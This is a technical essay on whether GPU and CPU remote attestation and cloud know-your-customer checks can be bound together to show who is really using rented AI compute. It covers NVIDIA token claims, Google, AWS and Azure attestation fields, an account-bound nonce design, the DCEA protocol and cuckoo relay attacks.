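# The gap between attesting a machine's state and attesting who is using it

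## What attestation proves and what a customer check proves

In remote attestation, a device signs a statement about its own hardware, firmware and software so that a distant party can check it. It is common in cloud computing, where companies rent machines they will never see. NVIDIA, which makes many of the GPUs that train and run large AI models, offers it on its data-centre chips.

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a business verifies who its customer is. Banks run these checks to prevent money laundering, and under several proposals, cloud providers would also run them on anyone who rents large amounts of computing power.

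Both procedures matter to AI policy because a company can rent a GPU in another country and use it over the internet. The chip's location then no longer determines who benefits from it, and governments have begun to write rules about the user as well. For example, a US rule in force since 19 November 2026 depends on where a data centre's customer, or that customer's ultimate parent, is headquartered (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

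An attestation can show that a particular genuine GPU is running particular firmware, but it doesn't identify who rents the GPU. A know-your-customer (KYC) file records who signed the contract, but not which chips ran the company's jobs or who was logged in. Connecting the two requires a binding, a cryptographic or procedural link that makes it hard to falsely combine two statements, such as a chip's report and an account's identity.

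Suppose a cloud provider, P, rents a server with eight GPUs to a company, A, whose identity P has verified. A verifier, V, perhaps an export-control agency, wants to know who uses the server. Another company, C, may be using it without V's knowledge, possibly because the rules bar C from renting it openly. Three roles are easy to confuse. The customer is the legal person that holds the account and passed the identity check, the tenant is whoever controls the software on the rented machine, and the end user is the party for whose benefit the computation runs. In an honest rental, A fills all three roles.

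### How a GPU attests to its own state

NVIDIA has published few details of its process. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it for the H100 chip from patents, presentations and experiments on the only open-source component, the driver module that runs in the operating system's kernel.

Attestation begins in the factory, where NVIDIA burns a unique private key into fuses on each chip. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the key, which identifies the chip as a genuine NVIDIA device and links through intermediate certificates to the company's root certificate.

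When the GPU starts, code in its read-only memory loads and authenticates the first piece of replaceable firmware and measures a set of security fuses. Measuring a component generally means computing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the component changes. The chip derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from the measurements and signs a certificate for that key with its fused key.

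When the verifier requests a report, it sends a nonce, a fresh random value, which the GPU includes in what it signs. Without the nonce, the operator could save a report from when the machine was in good order and present it later. A matching nonce shows that the GPU made the report after the request, but not who controls the machine.

The attestation report holds 64 measurement records and a block of metadata that identifies the driver and firmware versions. Each record contains the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The GPU signs the report with the attestation key.

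To check the report, the verifier first validates the certificate chain up to the root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and it checks with an NVIDIA service that no certificate in the chain has been revoked. It then verifies the signature on the report, downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values for that driver and firmware version, and compares them with the measurements. If any measurement doesn't match, the verifier determines that the GPU is not in an expected state.

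The outcome goes into a token, a small signed file that other programs can read. NVIDIA returns an overall token with the result for the whole request, plus a separate set of claims for each device, so P's server would produce eight sets of GPU claims.

Microsoft's *Attestation types and scenarios* describes two ways such a result can reach the relying party, which is whoever has to decide whether to trust the machine. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a token back and presents it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to the verifier. V could work either way, and in the example it is both verifier and relying party. The passport comparison is a little misleading for V's purpose because the token, unlike a passport, doesn't identify a person, only a machine that anyone might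 be using.

The design is also meant to protect the tenant from the provider. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe, the possible attacker is the provider's own administrator or someone who has broken into the provider's systems. The program that checks the GPU normally runs inside the tenant's confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the cloud provider's software. V, however, is worried about the tenant. If C controls the virtual machine, C gets the same protection A would and can obtain a flawless report on all eight GPUs.

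A report also does not establish who holds the chip an hour later. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker on the host can detach a GPU from one virtual machine and assign it to another. The GPU defends against this by wiping its memory before reuse, which keeps the old tenant's data from the new one but does not notify V of the change.

### Whether any field identifies a customer

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, currently at version 3.0, lists six claims for the overall token and 31 for each GPU. Thirteen of the 31 concern the files of reference values: whether the verifier could fetch them, whether their signatures and certificates are valid, and whether their versions match. Another five concern the report's own signature and certificates, and two concern the nonce. Five describe the hardware: its model, its unique identifier, a manufacturer identifier, a check on the chip's architecture, and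 an optional list of the connections between the GPU and the switches that join it to other GPUs. Three give the driver version, the firmware version, and the result of comparing measurements with reference values. One shows whether secure boot, which keeps the chip from running unsigned firmware, is on, and another shows whether debug facilities, which could expose what the chip is doing, are on. The last identifies the issuer of the token.

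None of the 31 identifies a customer, an account or a tenant.

One of the six overall claims is "sub", for subject, which is very unlikely to mean a customer, given the standard behind the token. NVIDIA defines it only as the subject of the claims. In the tokens that websites issue at login, by contrast, a field of the same name usually holds the user's identifier.

That standard is RFC 9711, *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's technical standards. It defines a token as a set of claims about an "entity", a word that "never refers to a person or organization". The hardware and software behind a website can therefore be an entity, but the company that runs the website cannot. The standard makes the same distinction for keys. In user authentication, a key belongs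 to a user or a service and is established by something the user or operator does, whereas in attestation the key belongs to a device and the manufacturer sets it up.

The standard describes 22 claims. One is the nonce, which must have at least 64 bits of entropy to prevent guessing. Three give the token's creation time, profile and intended use. The other 18 describe the entity, including its model, software, uptime and boot count. One of these, which is absent from NVIDIA's list, gives the device's location, but a tenant can work from anywhere.

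Two of the definitions touch on ownership, but neither identifies the owner. The claim for authorized boot means that the manufacturer controls the firmware and that even the enterprise that owns the device cannot replace it. The ordinary device identifier must never change, but a semipermanent one may change at events such as a factory reset or a change of ownership. A verifier that saw a new value could infer that some such event had happened, but it would not learn who the new owner was. A rental need not count as such an event.

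RFC 9711 allows a token to include a customer field. Anyone may write a profile, a document that adapts the token to a particular use, and a profile can add new claims and make them compulsory. But a GPU could not fill in the customer field itself, because it can hash its firmware but cannot observe a contract between P and A. The RFC does allow a verifier to add details it has looked up in a database, such as the manufacturer that matches a device's serial number. A verifier could look up the account in the same way, and the signature on the token would then cover the customer's name. The name would still be only as reliable as the database, which in practice would be P's.

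### What a KYC check establishes

Proposals for computing borrow from the settled meaning of *know your customer* in finance. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that the provider identify the customer as an entity, obtain a high-level account of what the computing power is for and, where relevant, investigate sublessors, the parties who rent it from the customer. Following US company-reporting rules, it defines a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over a company or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it.

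A customer check produces a statement about a legal person, based on documents. It is reasonably good evidence that A exists, that certain people own it, and that A gave a certain account of its plans. The provider checks once, when the customer signs up, and has to check again only if something prompts it to. The 2023 proposal suggests some prompts, such as a purchase of computing power well beyond what the stated project needs, or a pattern of use that looks like training a model when the customer had said it would only run one. If C takes over A's server and uses it in much the way A described, neither prompt applies.

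According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), providers already collect other information, including names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses, times of access and device identifiers. Some of this could expose C, for example if A's account suddenly received logins from C's offices, but C could easily avoid this by routing the connection through A's network. Few customers rent enough computing power for frontier AI, so a provider could also examine each one far more closely than an ordinary web-hosting client.

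*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further by requiring providers to log all access and usage under unique user identities, with regulators inspecting the logs. This comes closest to answering V's question, but the log would only show which login was used. Anyone with A's password would appear as A, and the log's accuracy would depend on P, who writes it.

In early 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs (*Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*). Licensing conditions for certain chip exports to China require the company that finally receives the chips to use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). It is doubtful that rigorous checks at sign-up can prevent unauthorized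 access months later without some evidence about the machines themselves.

### Two separate lines of work

The literature on AI chips mostly treats the two procedures separately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the field's proposals into 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. KYC is a monitoring mechanism (M3). Attestation appears twice under verification, as V1, in which a developer proves something about a job to a regulator, and as V4, in which a chip needs a regularly renewed licence to keep working. Ansari's examples of what V1 could prove are that a certain safety test ran, that a forbidden dataset was not used in training, or that the total computation stayed under a threshold. These are all facts about the job, and establishing whose job it was is left to M3.

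Ansari rates KYC as near-term and V1 as still needing research before it could withstand determined adversaries on AI accelerators. KYC's main weakness, according to Ansari, is that a customer can spread its work over several providers. Ansari also observes that export controls assume the end user can be verified after the sale but don't provide a way to do it. The taxonomy includes a recommendation from the research organisation RAND to pair technical detection methods with KYC. This means using both, whereas a binding would also make one depend on the other.

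*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the American non-profit MITRE and two companies, sorts evidence into three layers, none of which covers the party in control. The platform layer covers the hardware and firmware. The image layer covers the software that the tenant loaded, including containers and AI models. The runtime layer covers what the software does after it starts, with new evidence every 60 seconds by default.

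The framework treats people as consumers of evidence. Cloud providers, tenants, application operators and end users each have a question that attestation is meant to answer, and the end user's is whether a service is safe to send data to. (In the draft, an end user is someone who connects to a service, a narrower meaning than the party for whose benefit a computation runs.) Nobody in the scheme checks who the tenant is. The draft even considers a malicious insider on the tenant's side who has valid credentials and loads compromised software. Its remedy is to stop tenants from overriding the platform vendor's reference values, which limits what the insider can run but does not identify the insider.

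Spina and colleagues also argue that the provider should be able to see the platform layer and nothing above it, since the purpose of confidential computing is to hide the workload from the provider. This creates a tension with KYC, because P is the only party that has checked A's documents, yet the technology prevents P from looking inside A's machine.

### The links from chip to end user

To answer V's question, someone has to connect a chip to a virtual machine, the virtual machine to a cryptographic key, the key to an account, the account to a legal entity, and the legal entity to an end user.

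| Link | What V needs to know | Evidence available | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip to virtual machine | These eight GPUs serve this virtual machine | GPU and CPU attestation reports made for the same request | Chip manufacturers |
| Virtual machine to key | Software in this virtual machine holds this private key | CPU attestation report that includes a hash of the matching public key | CPU manufacturer |
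| Key to account | The key belongs to this account | None in the GPU token or the KYC file; the provider's own records | Provider |
| Account to legal entity | The account belongs to company A | KYC file | Provider, relying on A's documents |
| Legal entity to end user | A computes for itself or for parties it has declared | A's statement of purpose and of any sublessors | A |

Attestation can cover the first two links, but not with the GPU token alone. To link the chip to the virtual machine, Spina and colleagues require the GPU nonce to be derived by a fixed formula from the same inputs as the CPU nonce. The verifier can then recompute it and check that both reports answer the same request. Each GPU needs its own report, and if any report fails, the whole server fails. This link is weaker if someone can relay a genuine report from a different machine. It also depends on GPUs being assigned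 whole, since a provider that partitions a chip may have several tenants on it.

The report data links the virtual machine to a key. It is a field in the CPU's attestation report that software inside the virtual machine can fill with anything. If the software puts the hash of a public key there, the CPU's signature covers the hash, and V can then check that it is communicating with a holder of the private key. V can be sure that the holder is still the same virtual machine only if the software keeps the private key secret, which is a matter for the image layer. The key also doesn't identify who loaded the software, since C's software can generate one as easily as A's.

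From there on, V relies on people. P vouches for the next two links and A for the last, so this evidence comes from parties who might gain from a false answer, whereas the earlier evidence comes from manufacturers, who have little stake in who rents the server. The link from key to account is the one that neither procedure covers. A cryptographic binding could do the most good there, because a computer can check both a key and an account.

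When a device has several parts with their own attestation keys, RFC 9711 places one part's signed token inside another's. If the tokens were only sent side by side, an attacker could swap in a good token from another device. The same problem applies to a GPU report and a KYC certificate. If P sends V both in one message, they may each be genuine and still be unrelated.

### Four ways the server might be in use

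What a binding has to achieve depends on who is deceiving whom. Four cases cover the main possibilities.

| Case | What happens | Customer | Tenant | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own use | A runs its own work on the server | A | A | A |
| Lent access | A gives C its login or its private key | A | C | C |
| Resale | A sells C the use of the server | A | C, or A acting for C | C |
| Collusion | P knows that C is the user and helps to conceal it | A, on paper | C | C |

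The eight GPU reports can be identical in all four cases, apart from the nonces and signatures. They show that the GPUs are genuine, their firmware matches the reference values and debugging is off. The KYC file can also be identical, with A's name, owners and stated purpose. V could hold both the reports and the file and still be unable to tell own use from any of the other three cases.

When A lends out its access, P is honest and its records are accurate. The key belongs to the account, and the account belongs to A. Only the claim that A is the one using the key is false, and the evidence for that claim is A's word. Binding the chip to A's key does not help if A has handed the key over, unless something makes handing it over difficult or gives A something to lose by doing so.

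Resale breaks the same link but leaves more evidence, because C pays A and the two probably have a contract. If a KYC check asks about sublessors, A must also either disclose C or tell a lie that an investigator could later prove. Resale may be lawful, in which case V can complain only that nobody told it about C.

Collusion is a much harder case because P vouches for the two links in the middle and can falsify either. P can enter C's key under A's account or open the account in A's name with A's consent. Spina and colleagues distinguish evidence that V can check against the chip manufacturer's root certificate from evidence that passes through a verification service run by the cloud provider. If V suspects collusion, it should refuse the provider-run kind, which keeps P out of the evidence about the hardware and protects the links from the chip to the key. V must still rely on P's records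 to identify who holds the key.

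## What cloud providers already sign about the machine and its account

NVIDIA's token and the KYC file both lack the link from a key to an account, but some cloud providers already sign a version of it in their own attestation documents so that customers can write access rules. For example, a company that keeps encrypted data in the cloud may want to release the decryption key only to approved software running in its own account, so it needs evidence about the software and the account together. V could use the same fields for a different purpose.

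### Google's certificates and tokens

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that stores hashes of the software a computer loads at startup and signs them on request. Virtual machines usually use a software version called a virtual TPM. On Google's cloud, the hypervisor (the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones) manages the virtual TPM.

The virtual TPM signs with its own attestation key, and Google issues a certificate for that key. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes the process for machines with SEV, an older AMD technology that encrypts memory. The host requests the certificate from Google's certificate authority and stores it in the virtual TPM. The certificate can also identify the instance (the rented virtual machine) and its project, which groups a customer's machines and permissions. The tenant supplies none of this information,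 so neither A nor C can write another company's project into the certificate.

A verifier has to validate the certificate before relying on the project named in it, which is easy to get wrong. *Export function to extract and validate AK from server* (yawangwang, 2024) proposed a change to Google's open-source verification code. The code can accept an attestation key because its certificate leads back to a trusted root, or because the verifier has already put the key on its own list. A draft of the change read the instance details from the certificate in both cases. A reviewer pointed out that nobody had validated the certificate if the verifier had relied on its own list, and corrected the code before it was merged.

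Someone with access to A's project could also check a key against Google's records without the certificate, using a Google Cloud API that returns a virtual TPM's public keys for a given project, zone and instance.

Google's verification service turns attestation evidence into signed tokens. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists what the tokens contain for Confidential Space, a service that runs software containers in confidential virtual machines. The token includes the project's name and number, the instance's name and identifier, and the container's hash. If the machine has a GPU, the token also includes the GPU's unique identifier, driver version and firmware version. One signature therefore covers both a chip and an account, which is not true of NVIDIA's own token. But the signature is Google's, so V must trust Google that the GPU was serving that project. The service supports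 only the H100, and only one GPU per virtual machine, so it could not cover P's eight-GPU server.

The same token lists service accounts, which are identities that Google gives to programs instead of people. Google describes them as the validated accounts running the workload. According to a copy of Google's interface definition on the website Rust Digger, the service bases a claim about email addresses on credentials that the workload sends with its request, while claims about the platform come from the TPM data. If service accounts work the same way, the claim shows that the software held valid credentials for the account when it requested the token, which is closer to a login than to a measurement of the machine.

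Google Cloud issues similar tokens for ordinary confidential virtual machines. On Intel processors with TDX, Intel's technology for such machines, the token contains the project number, the instance identifier and the service accounts, along with 13 values about the processor and its measurements. Intel's hardware protects the measurements even from a hostile hypervisor, but the project number isn't one of them, so Intel doesn't vouch for it.

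Google will also sign the same account details without attestation. Anthropic's *Use WIF with Google Cloud*, a guide for customers who call Anthropic's models from Google's cloud, describes ordinary login tokens that can include the project, zone and instance name. Either way, the account information comes from Google's records.

### Amazon's registers and Microsoft's tokens

Amazon Web Services (AWS) includes account information in the attestation documents for Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments inside a rented machine. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six measurements, stored in numbered registers. Four of them concern the software and the certificate that signed it. Register 4 contains a hash of the rented machine's instance identifier. Register 3 contains a hash of the full name of the machine's role, a set of permissions that the customer defines and attaches to the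 machine. That name includes the customer's 12-digit account number.

V cannot read the account number out of a hash, so it has to get the role's full name from A or P, prepend 48 zero bytes, compute the SHA-384 hash and compare the result with register 3. If V knew only the role's short name, it could try every possible account number. That would take at most a trillion hashes, few enough for modern hardware to compute.

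The hypervisor produces the attestation document, and Amazon signs it with its own keys. No outside manufacturer is involved, because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister et al., 2025) excludes Nitro Enclaves from its survey of cloud attestation for that reason. None of the six measurements covers a GPU.

For ordinary rented machines, AWS (2025) introduced a separate kind of attestation based on a virtual TPM. It uses the same register numbers as the enclave format, but with different meanings. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, register 3 holds a measurement of firmware data, and register 4 holds a measurement of the code that starts the operating system. None of the listed registers contains the role or the instance identifier, so a verifier built only for the enclave format would look for the account in the wrong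 place.

Microsoft Azure is the weakest of the three for V's purpose. Eisoldt and colleagues examined its confidential virtual machines on AMD processors in early 2025. A layer of Microsoft software between the hardware and the customer's operating system requests the CPU's attestation report once, at startup, and stores it in the virtual TPM. Later verifiers get the stored copy, so it cannot contain their nonces. Microsoft's verification service can include a fresh value in its own token, but this shows only that the token is recent.

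Microsoft signs that token. The service runs in a protected environment that outsiders can measure, but its code is closed, so they can compare the measurement only with a value that Microsoft publishes. A hash in the CPU report covers the virtual TPM's key and the machine's security settings. Eisoldt and colleagues do not mention a customer or subscription among the contents.

They criticise all three companies for keeping control of software that customers are supposed to be able to verify without trusting the provider. The objection is fair if the aim is to keep data secret from the provider, but V has to rely on the provider's records for the account anyway.

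### Fields in the CPU's own report

Putting the account in the report that Intel's or AMD's hardware signs would prevent the provider from altering it afterwards, but the processor can sign a value without checking whether it is true.

The TDX report has one field for the identity of the virtual machine's owner and another for the owner's configuration. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes both as hashes. The host supplies them when it creates the virtual machine, and the processor repeats them in every later report. If P put a hash of A's account number in the identity field, V would have a document signed by Intel, but the signature would show only that the host supplied this value at launch and that nobody had changed it since. Google's tokens for TDX machines leave out both owner fields.

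The processor doesn't check the 64 bytes of report data either. The tenant's software chooses them for each report, whereas the host sets the owner fields once. If P's host put A's account number in the owner field and the software put a public key in the report data, a single signature would cover both. This would bind the key to the account, but P would still be vouching for the account, and the tenant could be C.

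AMD's equivalent technology, SEV-SNP, also has a 64-byte report-data field, plus a field called host data that the host sets at launch. Azure uses host data for groups of containers. The customer writes a policy listing the permitted containers, commands and settings, and the host includes the policy's hash in the launch. The host then passes the policy itself to a program inside the virtual machine, which hashes it and compares the result with host data. So the check takes place in software, and because that program was closed-source when Eisoldt and colleagues looked at it, outsiders had to trust Microsoft that it enforced the policy. (AMD also allows launch blocks signed by the customer, but Azure and AWS did not let customers supply them.)

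AMD, an outside party, vouches for one field in its report. It can issue a signing key to a particular cloud provider, and reports signed with that key contain the provider's identifier. AWS uses such keys. Azure and Google use chip-specific keys, so their reports contain a chip identifier instead. V can therefore rely on AMD for which provider or chip produced a report, but not for which customer was using the machine.

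| Field | Who sets it | When | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance and project in Google's virtual TPM certificate | Google | When the host requests the certificate | Google's records |
| Project and instance in Google's tokens | Google | When it issues a token | Google's records |
| Service accounts in Google's tokens | Google, probably from credentials the workload sends | When it issues a token | Google's check of the credentials |
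| Role and instance hashes in Nitro Enclaves | AWS's hypervisor | Before the enclave's software starts | AWS's records |
| TDX owner and owner configuration | Host | At launch | Nothing beyond the host's word |
| Report data, TDX and SEV-SNP | Software in the virtual machine | At each report | Nothing beyond the tenant's word |
| SEV-SNP host data | Host | At launch | The host's word, and sometimes a check by software in the virtual machine |
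| Provider identifier in SEV-SNP reports | AMD, through the key it issues | When the provider enrols | AMD's records |

### Data Center Execution Assurance

A TDX report does not show where the processor is. Rezabek and colleagues consider this a security hole, because memory encryption doesn't stop an attacker who can open the server. Researchers have built devices for under $1,000 that sit between a processor and its memory, and have used physical access to extract attestation keys. An operator with an extracted key could pass off an unprotected machine as a confidential one. Rezabek and colleagues propose Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which lets a remote verifier check that a confidential virtual machine is running in a known provider's data centre. It assumes that the provider would not attack its own servers.

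DCEA has two roots of trust, meaning parties whose keys the verifier accepts without further proof. The CPU manufacturer vouches for the TDX report, and the cloud provider certifies the TPM's permanent key. An attacker might combine genuine evidence from two different machines, so the protocol has to tie the TDX report to the TPM.

It does this partly by comparing the TPM's registers with TDX's, which should agree because both sets record the same startup. When a TPM measures a new item, it joins the register's old value to the new measurement, hashes the result and stores the hash, so the final value depends on every item and their order. TDX has one register for the virtual machine's initial contents (MRTD) and four that work like the TPM's (RTMR0 to RTMR3).

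| What is measured | TPM registers | TDX register |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | 0 | MRTD |
| Firmware data and configuration | 1 and 7 | RTMR0 |
| Kernel, initial RAM disk and boot parameters | 2 to 5 | RTMR1 |
| Operating-system applications | 8 to 15 | RTMR2 |

The raw values often don't match, and a program inside the virtual machine then has to reconstruct them from the log of startup events. Register assignments also differ between sources. Google's documentation puts the initial RAM disk and the kernel's command line in RTMR2, whereas Rezabek and colleagues put them in RTMR1. SEV-SNP has no comparable registers for software loaded after launch, so DCEA doesn't yet work with it.

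Even a perfect match cannot identify a machine, because two machines that start the same software have the same values. The TPM's certificate identifies the machine, and the TDX evidence contains a unique hardware identifier. To connect the two, software in the virtual machine puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in the TDX report data. The formal version of the protocol uses SHA384(*AK* ‖ *n*), where *AK* is that public key, *n* is the verifier's nonce and ‖ joins them end to end. The verifier can recompute this value and check that the TDX report and the TPM's signature refer to the same key and request.

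DCEA covers two kinds of rental. In a managed rental, the verifier compares the virtual TPM's signed registers with the TDX report. The provider runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM and also issues the TPM's certificate, so the result depends heavily on the provider's honesty.

In a bare-metal rental, the customer or another company gets the whole server and installs its own hypervisor, which the verifier does not trust. Intel's TXT feature measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM program into registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM. The virtual TPM's key works only while those registers hold approved values, so it stops working if someone installs a modified hypervisor. The physical TPM also signs a digest of that key, which links it to the provider's certificate. Rezabek and colleagues compared five providers and found that only Google fully supported both kinds of rental.

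The security proof compares DCEA with an imaginary processor that can attest to its own location. Under the standard used, universal composability, no outside observer can be able to tell the two apart, even when other protocols run alongside them. Rezabek and colleagues argue that ordinary TDX with DCEA meets this standard against an attacker who controls all the host's software. They construct a simulator that runs a pretend TPM and shows the attacker what the real protocol would have shown. If the attacker supplies TPM evidence from another machine, verification fails in the real protocol, and the simulator makes the imaginary processor fail too.

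The proof assumes that the manufacturers' keys are sound, that nobody tampers with the hardware and that the provider issues correct certificates. One step also uses a result that the underlying framework labels a conjecture. A more practical doubt is that evidence borrowed from another machine might be usable. The proof rules this out because the TPM key is tied to approved software, but the other machine might be running that software too. Its key would then work, and the defence would seem to depend on that software rejecting outside requests, or on the verifier comparing hardware identifiers with the provider's list.

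Rezabek and colleagues put the protocol's total running time at roughly 0.6 seconds. Over 500 trials per operation, a signed statement from a virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds, a TDX report on Google's cloud about 0.05 seconds, and the comparison of registers about 0.2 seconds. On bare metal, a physical TPM took about 0.55 seconds and a TDX report on a local machine about 1.1 seconds, which would bring the total to nearly two seconds. For a server that A rents for months, V could repeat the check every hour with almost no overhead.

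Rezabek and colleagues deliberately designed DCEA to trust the provider, treating the data centre as a neutral third party that would lose more in reputation than it could gain by cheating. *Mind the Gap*, a short follow-up by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, compares DCEA with an Intel scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement. The provider signs a list of the processors it owns, and each TDX report contains an identifier that a verifier can look up. This is simpler than DCEA but gives no evidence about the hypervisor. Both schemes rely on the provider's inventory, so a dishonest operator could take a machine out of the data centre and it would keep passing verification until its endorsement expired or someone updated the list.

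If its assumptions hold, DCEA proves that a particular virtual machine is running on hardware certified by a particular provider, but not which customer rented the hardware. A and C could each start the same software on P's server and get the same register values. Rezabek and colleagues want every virtual machine to have its own attestation key, and suggest a public registry to catch duplicates. The registry would record who issued each key and when, with an optional identifier for the virtual machine, but they do not propose recording the customer.

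Google's checks on its own machines have the same limit. According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024), the company's job scheduler tests a machine against a signed policy before giving it any work. The policy covers the identity, location and expected firmware of the machine's security components, but has no field for a customer.

DCEA could still help V on a cloud where the virtual TPM's certificate identifies the project. The TDX report would cover the TPM's key, and the certificate would connect that key to an account. However, Rezabek and colleagues suggest that the virtual machine could protect privacy by checking the TPM evidence internally and releasing only a yes or no. V would then never see the certificate, so it would lose the account information as well as the location details the tenant wanted to hide.

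### What the fields prove about A and C

Suppose P signs tokens like Google's, but for all eight GPUs, and V requests a new one every hour. If A itself uses the server, each token shows that P assigned those GPUs to a virtual machine in a certain project. V also needs P to confirm that the project belongs to A, since no field in the token contains a company's name. With that confirmation, V can connect the chips to A's KYC file. V can also catch some honest mistakes, such as two tokens that place the same GPU in different projects at the same time.

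If A lends C its login, none of the provider's fields has to change. The project still belongs to A, and C can use A's service accounts or roles and put whatever it likes in the report data. DCEA also succeeds, because the server is P's. The tokens give V no reason to suspect C, but they may be useful if V learns about C in some other way, because A would find it hard to deny that the work ran in its account.

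Collusion is worse because P controls most of the relevant fields. It could issue a certificate naming A's project for a machine that C rents, or have the host put A's account number in the TDX owner field, where Intel's hardware would sign it. Either would leave a signed false statement that V could use as evidence if it ever obtained P's real records. P can avoid that risk by letting C use an account in A's name, because every field would then be accurate and none would mention C.

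## Nonces tied to a customer account

Cloud providers fill in the fields that name an account, but the verifier chooses the nonce. V can send any value of the right length, and the GPU signs it without interpreting it. V could therefore hash A's account into the nonce and get back a report that covers the account and is signed by an NVIDIA chip. This would not require a new field in P's tokens or a change to NVIDIA's firmware.

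### Building the nonce

The design below combines documented parts and doesn't follow any single published proposal. V computes

*n* = H(purpose ‖ account identifier ‖ customer's public key ‖ random value ‖ expiry)

where H is a hash function. NVIDIA's GPUs take a 32-byte nonce, according to Intel (2026) in its documentation for Trust Authority, a service that verifies attestation evidence. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces exactly 32 bytes, so V can use its output unchanged. The fields might have these sizes:

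| Field | Contents in the example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A fixed label, "gpu-account-v1", padded with zeros | 16 bytes |
| Account identifier | SHA-256 hash of P's name and A's account number | 32 bytes |
| Customer's public key | A's Ed25519 key, a common type of signing key | 32 bytes |
| Random value | Fresh for each challenge | 32 bytes |
| Expiry | A time five minutes ahead, in seconds | 8 bytes |
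| Whole input | The five fields end to end | 120 bytes |
| Nonce | SHA-256 hash of the input | 32 bytes |

The sizes are fixed because H takes a single string of bytes. If they could vary, account 12 followed by key 345 would give the same string as account 123 followed by key 45.

V sends A the five fields. A's software computes the nonce, passes it to each of the eight GPUs and collects their reports. A then signs the nonce and the reports with the private key that matches the public key in the table, and returns everything to V. V recomputes *n* from its own copy of the fields, compares it with the nonce in each report, and checks A's signature and the time. Then it verifies the reports in the usual way.

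The CPU can answer the same challenge if the software in the virtual machine puts *n* in the first half of the report data and the hash of its own public key in the second half.

The purpose label stops anyone from reusing a report in another protocol that accepts the same kind of nonce. Since the expiry time is inside the hash, A can't extend it. The random value makes the nonce unpredictable and hides the account. Unlike with Amazon's role hash, an outsider can't find the account by trying every account number, because they would also have to guess 32 random bytes.

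V would need its own program to make the comparison, because existing software wouldn't do it automatically. Intel classifies the nonce in its GPU claims as informational and advises against using it in policies, the rules that Trust Authority applies to a token.

V could learn almost as much from a plain random nonce by keeping a table of which nonce it sent to which account. The hash is mainly useful when somebody else, such as a court or a second agency, has to check the result later, because V can disclose the five fields and anyone can recompute *n*. V should also sign the fields when it issues the challenge, so that a court can distinguish a real challenge from a forged one. A's account number and public key aren't secret, so C could pick a random value, compute a nonce for A's account and have any GPU sign it.

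### What a matching report proves

If all eight reports pass, their signatures show that genuine GPUs made them. Nobody can feasibly find a second set of fields with the same hash, so the GPUs signed a value that corresponds only to A's account. As with any nonce, they must have signed it after V issued the challenge. V therefore knows that some genuine GPUs answered a challenge made for A's account within the last five minutes.

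This does not prove that A controls the GPUs. A GPU signs whatever nonce the software gives it and has no information about where the nonce came from. The CPU likewise signs whatever report data it is given, without information about its source.

A's signature also shows that somebody with A's private key handled the reports. But the key could be in one country and the GPUs in another, linked only by messages. Suppose C is the tenant on P's server. V sends the challenge to A, A forwards the nonce to C, and C's software passes it to the GPUs and returns the reports for A to sign. V's checks of the account, the key and the eight chips all pass, even though C is the one using the server.

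The same weakness appears when an authority issues certificates. Reddy (2026), announcing a draft standard on key binding, warned that checking attestation evidence and a private key separately can allow someone to substitute a different key or relay the evidence. V's challenge improves on two separate files by putting the account and the chip's answer under one signature, but it still treats possession of the key and access to the GPU as separate facts.

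### Cuckoo attacks

In a relay, someone passes on a genuine report from one machine as if it came from another. *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) described this problem for personal computers and called it a cuckoo attack. Alice wants to know whether her computer is safe to use, so she connects a device she trusts and requests an attestation from the computer's TPM. Malware on the computer forwards the request to a machine the attacker owns. That machine's TPM returns a genuine attestation of clean software, so Alice types her password into the infected computer.

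The manufacturer's certificate shows that the signing key belongs to some TPM, but Alice needs to know that it belongs to the one in her computer.

Parno expressed the situation in predicate logic, using six axioms and five assumptions, and derived a contradiction in which Alice's computer is both trusted and untrusted. The faulty axiom was that a TPM is in a computer whenever the computer reports that it is. Disconnecting the network doesn't fix the problem, because an attacker who owns the second TPM can extract its key beforehand and give it to the malware.

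Parno also considered timing: because messages can't travel faster than light, a verifier could in principle reject any answer that took too long. But TPMs of that period needed half a second or more for the operation, and the time varied a lot. Light can circle the earth almost four times in half a second. Hardware is faster now, but not fast enough to make this easy. A TDX report on Google's cloud takes about 0.05 seconds, in which light travels 15,000 kilometres.

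Parno's proposed repairs replace the faulty axiom with better evidence of where the TPM is. Alice could connect to the TPM through a dedicated port, or the manufacturer could print a hash of the computer's identity on the case. V can't plug anything into P's server, so V needs someone it trusts to say which chips are inside.

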